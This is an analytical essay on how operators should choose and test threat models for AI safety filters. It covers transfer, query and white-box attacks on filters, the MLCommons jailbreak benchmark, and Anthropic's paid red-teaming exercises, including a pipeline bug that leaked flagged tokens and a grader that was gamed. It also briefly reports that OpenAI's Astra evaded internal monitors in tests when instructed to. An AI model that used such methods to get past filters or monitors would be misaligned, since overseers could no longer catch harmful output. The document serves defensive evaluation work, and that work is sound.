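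Google's and Mistral's filters are easy for other companies to adapt. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page invites developers to fine-tune the ShieldGemma models. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Shieldstral follows plain-language policies without retraining and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* adds that the model returns a continuous score and that Mistral offers no hosted version, so users must run it themselves. An attacker can run Shieldstral on the same inexpensive hardware, with no account to lose and no limit on queries.

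Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a risk of open-weight models in general, because the weights may turn out to be dangerous. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, counts it as an advantage in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, because the filter can't be taken away from people who depend on it.

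The planned closure of Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity, shows an advantage of open filters that can be downloaded. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the service to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end after 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Anyone who built a forum's moderation around it has to find another filter, but they could have kept running an open one they had downloaded.

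An operator that can build its own filter can wait to publish the weights, because it can still release them later but can't withdraw them once they are public. A small forum or start-up usually can't build one, so it realistically has to choose between a published filter and no filter. It can fine-tune the published filter on examples from its own users, which makes the attackers' copy less exact, and it can limit queries to its own service, but attackers can still practice on the public version.

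## Which attackers a defender should guard against

An operator can't prepare equally well for everyone who might attack its filter, because each protection takes engineering time and many also block honest customers or slow the service. Some researchers say a defender should prepare for the most capable attacker, because that covers everyone else. Others say most defenders will never face such an attacker and shouldn't build protections against one.

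### The argument for the white-box attacker

The worst-case argument has four premises:

1. An attacker with the filter's weights can do everything that a less capable attacker can do.
2. Nobody knows who will attack the filter, or with what methods.
3. Secrets leak, so an attacker who lacks the weights today may have them next year.
4. Developers can build a filter that withstands white-box attackers at an acceptable cost.

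If all four are true, the defender should build that filter and need not study the other attackers.

The ordering of attackers by capability supports the first premise. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) likewise write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues support the second premise, arguing that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

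A defense against a stronger attacker also protects against a weaker one only if the stronger attacker may send every input that the weaker one may send. Image researchers often test defenses against white-box attackers who can change each pixel only slightly, but real attackers have no such limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best defended of its kind. Nobody had broken it with changes of up to 30% of the brightness range per pixel. When the researchers ignored that limit and altered only the background, the digits stayed readable but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the classifier and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

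Tests of safety filters can have the same gap. If white-box testers change only a few words of each request, their results don't cover a customer who rewrites the whole request.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The standard protection against white-box attackers is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Sitawarin and colleagues compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with the best adversarially trained one of the same design. The undefended model classified 80.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the adversarially trained model classified 63.0% correctly. Under the strongest transfer attack, the adversarially trained model's accuracy still fell to 36.2%.

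### The argument for realistic attackers

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Real attackers use the cheapest method that works, which is seldom a white-box attack.
2. Making a classifier robust to the worst case causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.
3. Most inputs come from people who aren't attacking, so those mistakes do a lot of damage.

On this view, a defender should guard against attackers it has seen or has good reason to expect.

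Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an altered picture indistinguishable from the original, as many papers on image defences assumed, but found no compelling example. They note that an attacker trying to confuse a self-driving car, a scenario often used in those papers, could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it.

One way to describe attackers is by what they have to preserve. Someone who posts a prohibited picture of a particular person must keep that person recognizable, while a spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. People who attack a safety filter are more like the spammer.

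The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues discuss is to submit unaltered inputs and wait for the classifier to make a mistake. A defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. For a safety filter, this is true only if the defence makes the filter miss plainly worded harmful requests more often, because extra false alarms don't help someone who wants a harmful answer.

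Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about how much the number of possible errors matters. He thinks security depends more on whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. On this view, a filter with many scattered errors could be safer than one with a single error that everyone can exploit. He also thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is.

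### Evidence about real attackers

The best-known evidence for the realistic position is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks.

In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

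This sample could easily have missed the most successful attackers. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score, so it would not have been among the uncertain cases. An incident database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

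Attackers can also search methodically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would try random changes and keep the best one, much as a gradient-based attack does. The gradient mainly helps the attacker find the important parts of the input sooner. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is therefore not evidence that they don't optimize their attacks.

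The case for focusing on simple attackers also varies by field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for network intrusion detection systems, partly because their operators don't design them to take queries from outsiders. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which are built to take such queries.

Lack of skill may limit attackers less than it did in 2022. OpenAI uses AI models to write jailbreak attempts for its tests, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An outsider with a similar tool could run a sophisticated attack without understanding it. Defenders should therefore keep checking whether the 2022 findings about attackers' behavior still hold.

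Apruzzese and colleagues argue that counting only queries misses the time people spend on an attack. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

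### PubDef's middle course

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, even though companies use them inside larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam detection. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end.

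Sitawarin and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their approach, the operator keeps the weights secret and uses controls such as rate limits and monitoring against query attacks. Because those controls can't stop attacks prepared on public models, the operator then trains the classifier, which they call PubDef, to resist them.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why defenders have an advantage over transfer-only attackers. If an attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, it always produces the same kind of inputs, so the defender can run the procedure too and train on the results. A white-box attacker would respond to the retrained model with new inputs, but a transfer-only attacker can't see that the model has changed.

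Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef on all 264 combinations of public model and attack algorithm in their threat model, but trained it on only a few. They grouped the public models by training method and took one from each group, which gave three surrogates for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10. They made the training examples with a single, fairly simple attack algorithm. Because these examples don't depend on the model being trained, the researchers could make them once, before training. They estimate that training PubDef takes about half as long as adversarial training.

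| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lost about two percentage points of accuracy when not under attack, but it did far better under attack than the adversarially trained model. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy under attack as 62%. PubDef was as accurate under the strongest transfer attack as the adversarially trained model was under no attack. It also held up against attacks it had not trained on, with 63.0% accuracy against the worst of them, compared with 70.6% against the attacks it had trained on.

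A smaller experiment suggests that one broadly trained classifier is better than several specialized ones. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four models, each against attacks from a different surrogate. A defender who chose among them at random, in the best possible proportions, would be right 73.0% of the time. A single model trained against all four attacks was right more than 90% of the time against each.

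PubDef's protection depends entirely on the other controls. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs, a known defence against query attacks, raised accuracy under that attack to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%. The small loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore the whole loss only if the operator can stop query attacks without changing the classifier or its inputs.

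### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

Whether worst-case robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A second defended classifier was more accurate than the first on ordinary pictures and more robust than the undefended one, but neither advantage was large enough to make it the best choice at any attack rate.

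The break-even point is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacks, and that an error on an attack does k times as much damage as an error on an ordinary input. The defence is worthwhile if

p × k × g > (1 − p) × c,

which is the same as

p > c / (c + kg).

On ImageNet, PubDef loses 1.8 points of accuracy when there is no attack and gains 63.0 under attack, while adversarial training loses 17.4 and gains 36.2. The table shows how common attacks must be for each defence to be better than no defence.

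| Defence | Both errors equally harmful | Error on an attack 100 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 32.5% | 0.5% |

Suppose a filter receives 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests a day, so attacks make up about 1% of traffic. If all errors were equally harmful, the operator should use neither defence. If missing an attack did 100 times as much damage as blocking a harmless request, even adversarial training would be better than no defence.

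The objection that worst-case robustness requires too much sacrifice is therefore much stronger for a spam filter than for a filter meant to stop people from making biological weapons. These percentages come from image classifiers and assume that every attacker uses the strongest transfer attack. An operator would therefore need to measure c and g for its own filter. It would also have to separately count attackers who have the weights, because PubDef's gain against them is zero.

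### Which of PubDef's assumptions fail for language models

Most of PubDef's assumptions are weaker for a filter that reads text.

| PubDef's assumption | For a language-model filter |
|---|---|
| The weights are secret | True of a private filter, false of a published one |
| Attackers can't train their own surrogate | False, because anyone can download safety datasets and base models |
| Other controls stop query attacks | Doubtful, because chat services allow repeated requests and detectors of related queries remain unproven on text |
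| Attackers make only small changes | False, because they can rewrite the whole request |
| The defender can list the possible attacks | False, because custom surrogates and free rewriting make the list endless |

The limit on changes also lets researchers label training pictures automatically because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, they can assume a slightly altered picture still belongs to its original class. A reworded request, however, may no longer ask for anything harmful, so a person or another model has to check each one before adding it to the training data. Without this check, the filter may learn to block harmless text that resembles an attack.

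A defender can still use part of the method by preparing attacks on several public filters, discarding those that have lost their harmful meaning, and training its own filter on the rest. This should help against attackers who use the same public filters in obvious ways, but it offers little assurance against other attackers.

White-box attackers are also a realistic threat to an operator that deploys a published filter unchanged. In that case, the two positions lead to the same advice.

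### A small model that tries the request first

Transfer can also help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard that depends on attacks working on more than one model. Before the main model receives a request, a much smaller "draft" model writes 20 answers, which the user never sees. An existing safety filter reads each draft together with the request, and the system blocks the request if the filter judges more than 15% of the drafts unsafe.

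If an attack made for the main model also works on the small one, some of the drafts will contain harmful text. The filter can then judge these drafts as well as the request, which makes a disguised request easier to recognize. With 20 drafts, the system blocks the request if at least four are unsafe, so the small model doesn't have to fail every time. The table shows how often the system blocks the request if each draft has the same independent chance of being unsafe.

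| Chance that a draft is unsafe | Chance that the system blocks the request |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Real drafts of the same request probably resemble one another, so the actual change from passing to blocking would be less sharp.

Cai and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to judge the drafts and compared this system with Llama Guard 2 given only the request, which missed more attacks. The best draft model reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average, but the reduction was 57% for one automated attack method and less than 8% for another. Attacks from the first method generally transferred better to small models, so the system helped most where its central assumption was true.

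The reduction averaged 17.4% compared with an output filter that read the main model's full answer. The standard deviation was 44.7%, so the draft system probably did worse in some tests. The draft system rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the output filter had to wait for the main model and could take more than five minutes. For harmless requests, which the main model has to answer anyway, the drafts added 0.59% to the response time.

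Both systems allowed about 98% of harmless requests. The requests were general questions on subjects such as writing and reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems would treat a chemist or a security researcher whose legitimate questions sound dangerous. A small, poorly trained model might answer such a question unsafely when the main model would not, and the system would then block an honest customer.

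The draft system should work best against transfer-only attackers, because they need an attack that works on many models, and such an attack is more likely to work on the draft model too. An attacker who can query the main model could look for an attack that works only on that model. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently. However, the attacks in their main experiments were designed to fool the large models, not to evade the drafts.

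Difficult subjects may also be a problem. One of the draft models has only 125 million parameters, far too few to give useful help with advanced biology. Its drafts might therefore look harmless even when the main model could give a dangerous answer.

### Ranking attackers by expected harm

An operator choosing between protections can roughly estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attacker by multiplying the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success would cause. The figures below are invented.

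| Attacker | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who reuse published attacks | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 10 |
| Transfer-only attackers | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| Holders of stolen weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 80 |

Holders of stolen weights rank first, with a harm of 1,000, although they appear only once in ten years on average. They would rank below the transfer-only attackers if that harm were under 625, and below the people who reuse published attacks if it were under 125. At a harm of 100, their score would be 8 and they would rank last.

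The ranking therefore depends most on the estimated harm from rare disasters, which is the figure the operator knows least about. Operators can roughly estimate from logs how many people reuse published attacks, and they can test how often those attacks succeed. Nobody has comparable data on rare disasters, and an estimate of their harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The operator can check the ranking by recalculating the scores across the plausible range of harm. In this example, transfer-only attackers rank first or second whether the harm from stolen weights is 100 or 1,000, so preparing for them is a fairly safe choice.

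When choosing which attacker to guard against first, an operator should consider how much work each protection takes as well as the attacker's score. Suppose blocking published attacks takes one week of work and removes 9 points of expected harm. Training against transfer attacks takes 10 weeks and removes 25 points, and better security for the weights takes 50 weeks and removes 40. The first measure removes 9 points per week of work, the second 2.5 and the third 0.8. The operator should start with the published attacks, even though the people who reuse them have the lowest score in the table.

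One attacker's success can also help others. If someone with stolen weights finds a universal attack and publishes it, the people who reuse attacks may succeed 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, which would raise their score from 10 to 200. An estimate of the harm from stolen weights should include this increase, or the operator will spend too little on protecting the weights.

### The attackers OpenAI plans for

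OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, describes the attackers the model's safeguards are meant to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. For biology and chemistry, the "High" level concerns a novice trying to obtain a known pathogen, and the "Critical" level concerns an expert trying to create a new one. OpenAI also considers how the obstacles differ for lone attackers, non-state groups, state programs, insiders and autonomous agents.

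At the High level, OpenAI expects attackers mainly to probe the system persistently for dangerous information, which makes query-based attackers central to the threat model. It is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to their problems. Anthropic concentrates on universal attacks for a similar reason. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow attackers down.

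Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the company considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Its worst scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The threats it lists include reusable jailbreaks, repeated attempts, compromised accounts of trusted users, and harmful projects split into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that others could reuse widely.

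A filter that scores one request and one answer at a time can't reliably recognize a project split across many conversations. OpenAI therefore assesses risk for a whole operation or campaign and uses monitoring as well as filters. A defender who adopted the same threat model but deployed only an input and an output filter would not reliably catch these split projects.

OpenAI treats theft as a separate problem and protects Astra's weights with encryption and access controls. Someone who stole the main model could run it without any filters, so better filters would not stop them. Sitawarin and colleagues propose a similar division between training and other controls.

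The threat model also includes harm that the AI model causes on its own, without a malicious user. OpenAI uses a separate monitor to inspect Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior. In some tests, the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to. A defender who worries about this has to consider what the model knows about the monitor as well as what outside attackers know about the filters.

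OpenAI withholds its detailed biological scenarios because they might help attackers, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents other researchers from judging whether the scenarios cover the most likely attackers.

### Looser filters for trusted users

Operators can apply different filters to different users. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that accounts it considers higher risk will face broader refusals. Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities will go first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access program. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

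Anthropic appears to use a similar arrangement. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes Anthropic's Mythos as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with fewer safety classifiers active.

The break-even calculation can justify a looser filter for vetted security researchers than for the public. If attacks make up 1% of requests from the public but only 0.001% of requests from the researchers, a filter strict enough for the public would block a great deal of legitimate research for each attack it stopped.

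Giving vetted users a looser filter makes their accounts more valuable to attackers. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time against the public filter and 50% of the time against the looser one. One attempt from a researcher's stolen account then produces as many successes on average as 50 attempts from an ordinary account, and it may attract less suspicion. An operator that offers looser filters therefore needs strong login security for vetted users and a way to notice when an account's behavior suddenly changes.

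## Testing a filter against a stated attacker

After deciding which attackers to guard against, an operator has to test whether its filter stops them. It usually asks testers to play the attacker and counts how often they succeed. The count is evidence about the stated attacker only if the testers worked under conditions similar to that attacker's.

### Matching the tester to the attacker

Testers need the same access, feedback, surrogates and time as the attacker, and the operator has to judge success by what the attacker wants. Suppose an operator worries about customers who see only refusals, can download public filters to use as surrogates, and may spend a month on an attack. A tester with one day and no surrogates is much weaker than those customers, so the operator learns little if the tester fails.

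Giving testers too much access is safer than giving them too little. If a tester who sees exact scores uses them well and still fails, customers who see only refusals will probably fail too. If the tester succeeds, the operator still has to find out whether a customer could have developed the same attack from refusals alone.

Many tests give testers both an advantage and a disadvantage compared with real attackers. When Anthropic invited people to attack its filters, it told them which of the answers they obtained were detailed enough to count, which an amateur attacker could hardly judge. But a real attacker might work for longer and have more to gain. The success rate in such a test could therefore be higher or lower than a real attacker's.

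| Test that the filter passes | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of known prompts | The filter blocks these prompts and probably close copies | Attackers who change their prompts after a refusal |
| Attacks prepared on public surrogates | The filter resists transfer-only attackers with similar surrogates | Attackers with better surrogates, or with queries |
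| An automated attack with limited queries | The filter resists that method within that budget | Other methods and larger budgets |
| A white-box attack built for this filter | The filter probably resists weaker attackers too | Whether the attack was any good |
| A human exercise with prizes | The filter resists people of similar skill for a similar time | Longer efforts and better tools |

A transfer test also depends on the choice of surrogates, and a poor choice makes the filter look stronger than it is.

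### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

The easiest test replays a fixed set of harmful prompts. It is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, because both face the same prompts, and for noticing when an update lets through attacks that the old version blocked. But it doesn't show whether the filter would stop an attacker who writes new prompts when the first ones fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences for language models using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Most of those defences had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues note that many developers test on published prompts that worked on earlier models.

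Athalye and Carlini made a similar complaint in 2018 about image defences whose developers claimed security against an "oblivious" attacker, who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and a colleague had introduced this attacker only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against it. Testing a filter on prompts written before it existed also tests it against an oblivious attacker.

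Developers can make a fixed set of attacks harder to block. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved filters on synthetic attacks that included types absent from the training data and some designed to get past filters. The model blocked 14% of the attacks on its own and over 95% with the filters. This is better evidence than a replay of old prompts, but none of the attacks could change in response to a refusal.

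### The MLCommons benchmark

A fixed test can still be informative if it clearly specifies the attacker. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The attacker has black-box access and submits a single text prompt, with no follow-up. The benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images, AI systems that use tools, attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions, and attacks that tamper with training or require the model's weights. The threat model therefore leaves out rewording a request after a refusal, which any chatbot user can do.

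The researchers selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. They gave each request to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then altered by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. In this release they tested models rather than complete pipelines with filters, though the same method would work on a pipeline.

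The 18.65% success rate is an average over 11 attacks, so it understates the success of an attacker who knows which one works best. Several kinds of attack succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, while the most effective kind succeeded 35.7% of the time. An attacker who could try all 11 on every request would do even better. At least one attack would work about 90% of the time if their successes were independent, but the figure would stay at 18.65% if they all worked on the same requests.

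Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when given the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests. The automated judge may also have missed unsafe answers in unusual formats. Only the first explanation is reassuring, though a model that refuses anything resembling an attack may also refuse harmless requests.

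The judge is a serious weakness. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Those error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65%. The human-labeled answers were probably harder to judge than most. Nobody can therefore use these error rates to correct the 18.65%, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating such figures as precise.

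MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. This makes a good score more meaningful, but the attacks still aren't adaptive.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Research on image classifiers shows that even adaptive tests can overstate a defence's strength. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences that leading conferences had recently accepted. By then nearly all developers of image defences were trying adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The researchers still circumvented all 13, and reduced most of the classifiers to the accuracy of a baseline model.

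Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat the 13 defences. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had built complicated attacks where a simple one would have worked better, because the whole defence depended on one or two components. No single strategy defeated all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. This suggests asking testers to look for the component a pipeline depends on most, as well as running standard attacks on the whole system.

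Image defences have improved only partly since then. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests but is hard to apply to large models. Some other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes too small to see.

### When a failed attack is the tester's fault

An attack may fail because the filter is strong or because the attack is bad. If white-box testers get harmful answers on 4% of tasks and testers who see only refusals succeed on 11%, the white-box test was faulty, and the operator should not report 4% as the worst case.

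This can happen when a defence hides its gradient, as one of the 13 was designed to do. Against such defences, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes had more success with methods meant for black-box attackers, which need only scores or labels.

Carlini and colleagues recommend further checks for image attacks. An attack should succeed more often when it can make larger changes to the image, and with very large changes the classifier should do no better than guessing. Testers can run similar checks on a safety filter. Attacks should succeed more often as the testers get more queries, and they should produce harmful answers when the operator switches the filter off. If the attacks fail even with the filter off, their failure against the filter is not evidence that it works.

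Sharma and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a sample of prompts from their human testers. With both filters on, the attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time. The same attacks succeeded only 14% of the time on the same model without filters, and 16% on a model with no safety training. The researchers think the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. The filters therefore account only for the drop from 14% to 0.5%, since the other 86% of attacks failed even without them.

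### Human tests of Anthropic's filters

People can adapt, so Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its filters. For the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. Participants had black-box access to a model with an input filter and an output filter, and Anthropic described the architecture to them. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all ten. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average for a model without safeguards. For most of the exercise, participants could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

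They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but none contained answers to more than five at detail similar to that model's.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog in 2025 that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. He is right about attackers who need only one answer. But an attacker who needs ten in a row, with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer each time, gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that partial successes are of little help to amateurs, though they stress that the calculation is only illustrative. Reports that give the number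 of questions answered, as theirs does, are useful to readers worried about either kind of attacker.

The exercise also tested the grading and the software around the filters. Most of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that matched many of the grader's criteria. One participant's apparent universal attack came from a programming error in the pipeline, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had correctly flagged an answer. A real attacker could exploit such an error just as well as a weakness in the filter, so operators should test the whole system as customers will use it.

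The filters in this exercise refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot nearly useless. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and used 23.7% more compute. But the participants never attacked that version, so its low refusal rate can't be combined with the first version's resistance to human testers as if both described one filter.

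The length of a test can change its result. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of the four had a universal attack, and Anthropic considered another a borderline case.

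The test conditions helped the participants in two ways. They got quick feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not change the filters during the test. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly triggered a filter and fix any weakness it found.

### The successor and its test results

After further testing exposed weaknesses in the first design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange" filter that reads the request and the answer together, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This filter took more compute to run, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations.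 It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier. The combination works well partly because the probe's errors overlap less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' errors do with each other.

Participants attacked each version through an API, trying to get answers to eight questions, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five questions at half the detail of an unprotected model.

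| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version was tested for an estimated 1,736 hours. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, and nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions at half detail. Anthropic says that the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs when it guards Claude Opus 4's traffic, and that refusals have fallen by 87% since the original system. That comparison uses the old figure of 0.38%, and refusals fell by only about a third compared with the newer build of separate filters in the table. Some of the refused requests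 may have been harmful, so the share refused by mistake could be lower than 0.050%.

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the evidence that it is more robust is much weaker than the evidence that it saves computing. Its rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the first and last systems in the table were equally vulnerable per attempt, the last would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The tests also differed, because the researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

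In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, no participant in the paid exercise found an attack that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the program did find universal attacks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,736 hours of testing on the final version therefore don't show that it would withstand a similar effort by outside experts.

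### What zero successes show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate p need not be zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of attempts.

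| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the attack's true success rate were above the bound, this many failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A low bound can still leave a large risk, since a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts.

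The attempts must also be independent, and in practice many are not. If testers try 10 attacks on 30 questions each, they make 300 attempts. But if each attack works on either every question or none, they have made only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Attempts in human exercises are probably related too. Participants made about 114 attempts per hour against Anthropic's final version, so many were probably variations on one idea.

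Counting people may be better. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first exercise found a universal attack, which puts an upper bound of 1.6% on each participant's chance of success if they worked independently. In the public demonstration, one entry among 339 participants succeeded, or about 0.3%. The two exercises differed in system, questions and length, but the figures show that finding no attack in one exercise is compatible with finding one when more people try.

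The bound applies only to the distribution of attacks the testers drew from. Suppose 0.5% of those attacks exploit a gap in the filter and always work, while the rest always fail. Testers who draw 300 at random will miss the gap 22% of the time and report an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for attacks drawn at random, but an attacker who finds the gap will keep using it and always succeed.

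Attackers also improve with practice, so their success rate is not constant. If participants in the public demonstration spread their hours evenly over the seven days, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five without anyone passing all eight questions. The equivalent upper bound on the hourly success rate is 3/2,640, or one success per 880 hours. In the last two days, four people succeeded in about 1,060 hours, more than three times that rate. Some presumably needed the first five days to work through the earlier questions and learn how the filters behaved.

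### What a test report should state

Besides the threat model, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack they tried, with its settings, and the classifier's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) fills in Carlini and colleagues' checklist for an image defence, but its threat model entry lists components that the defence does not use, such as a detector or a noise remover. The entry does not specify what the attacker wants or can do.

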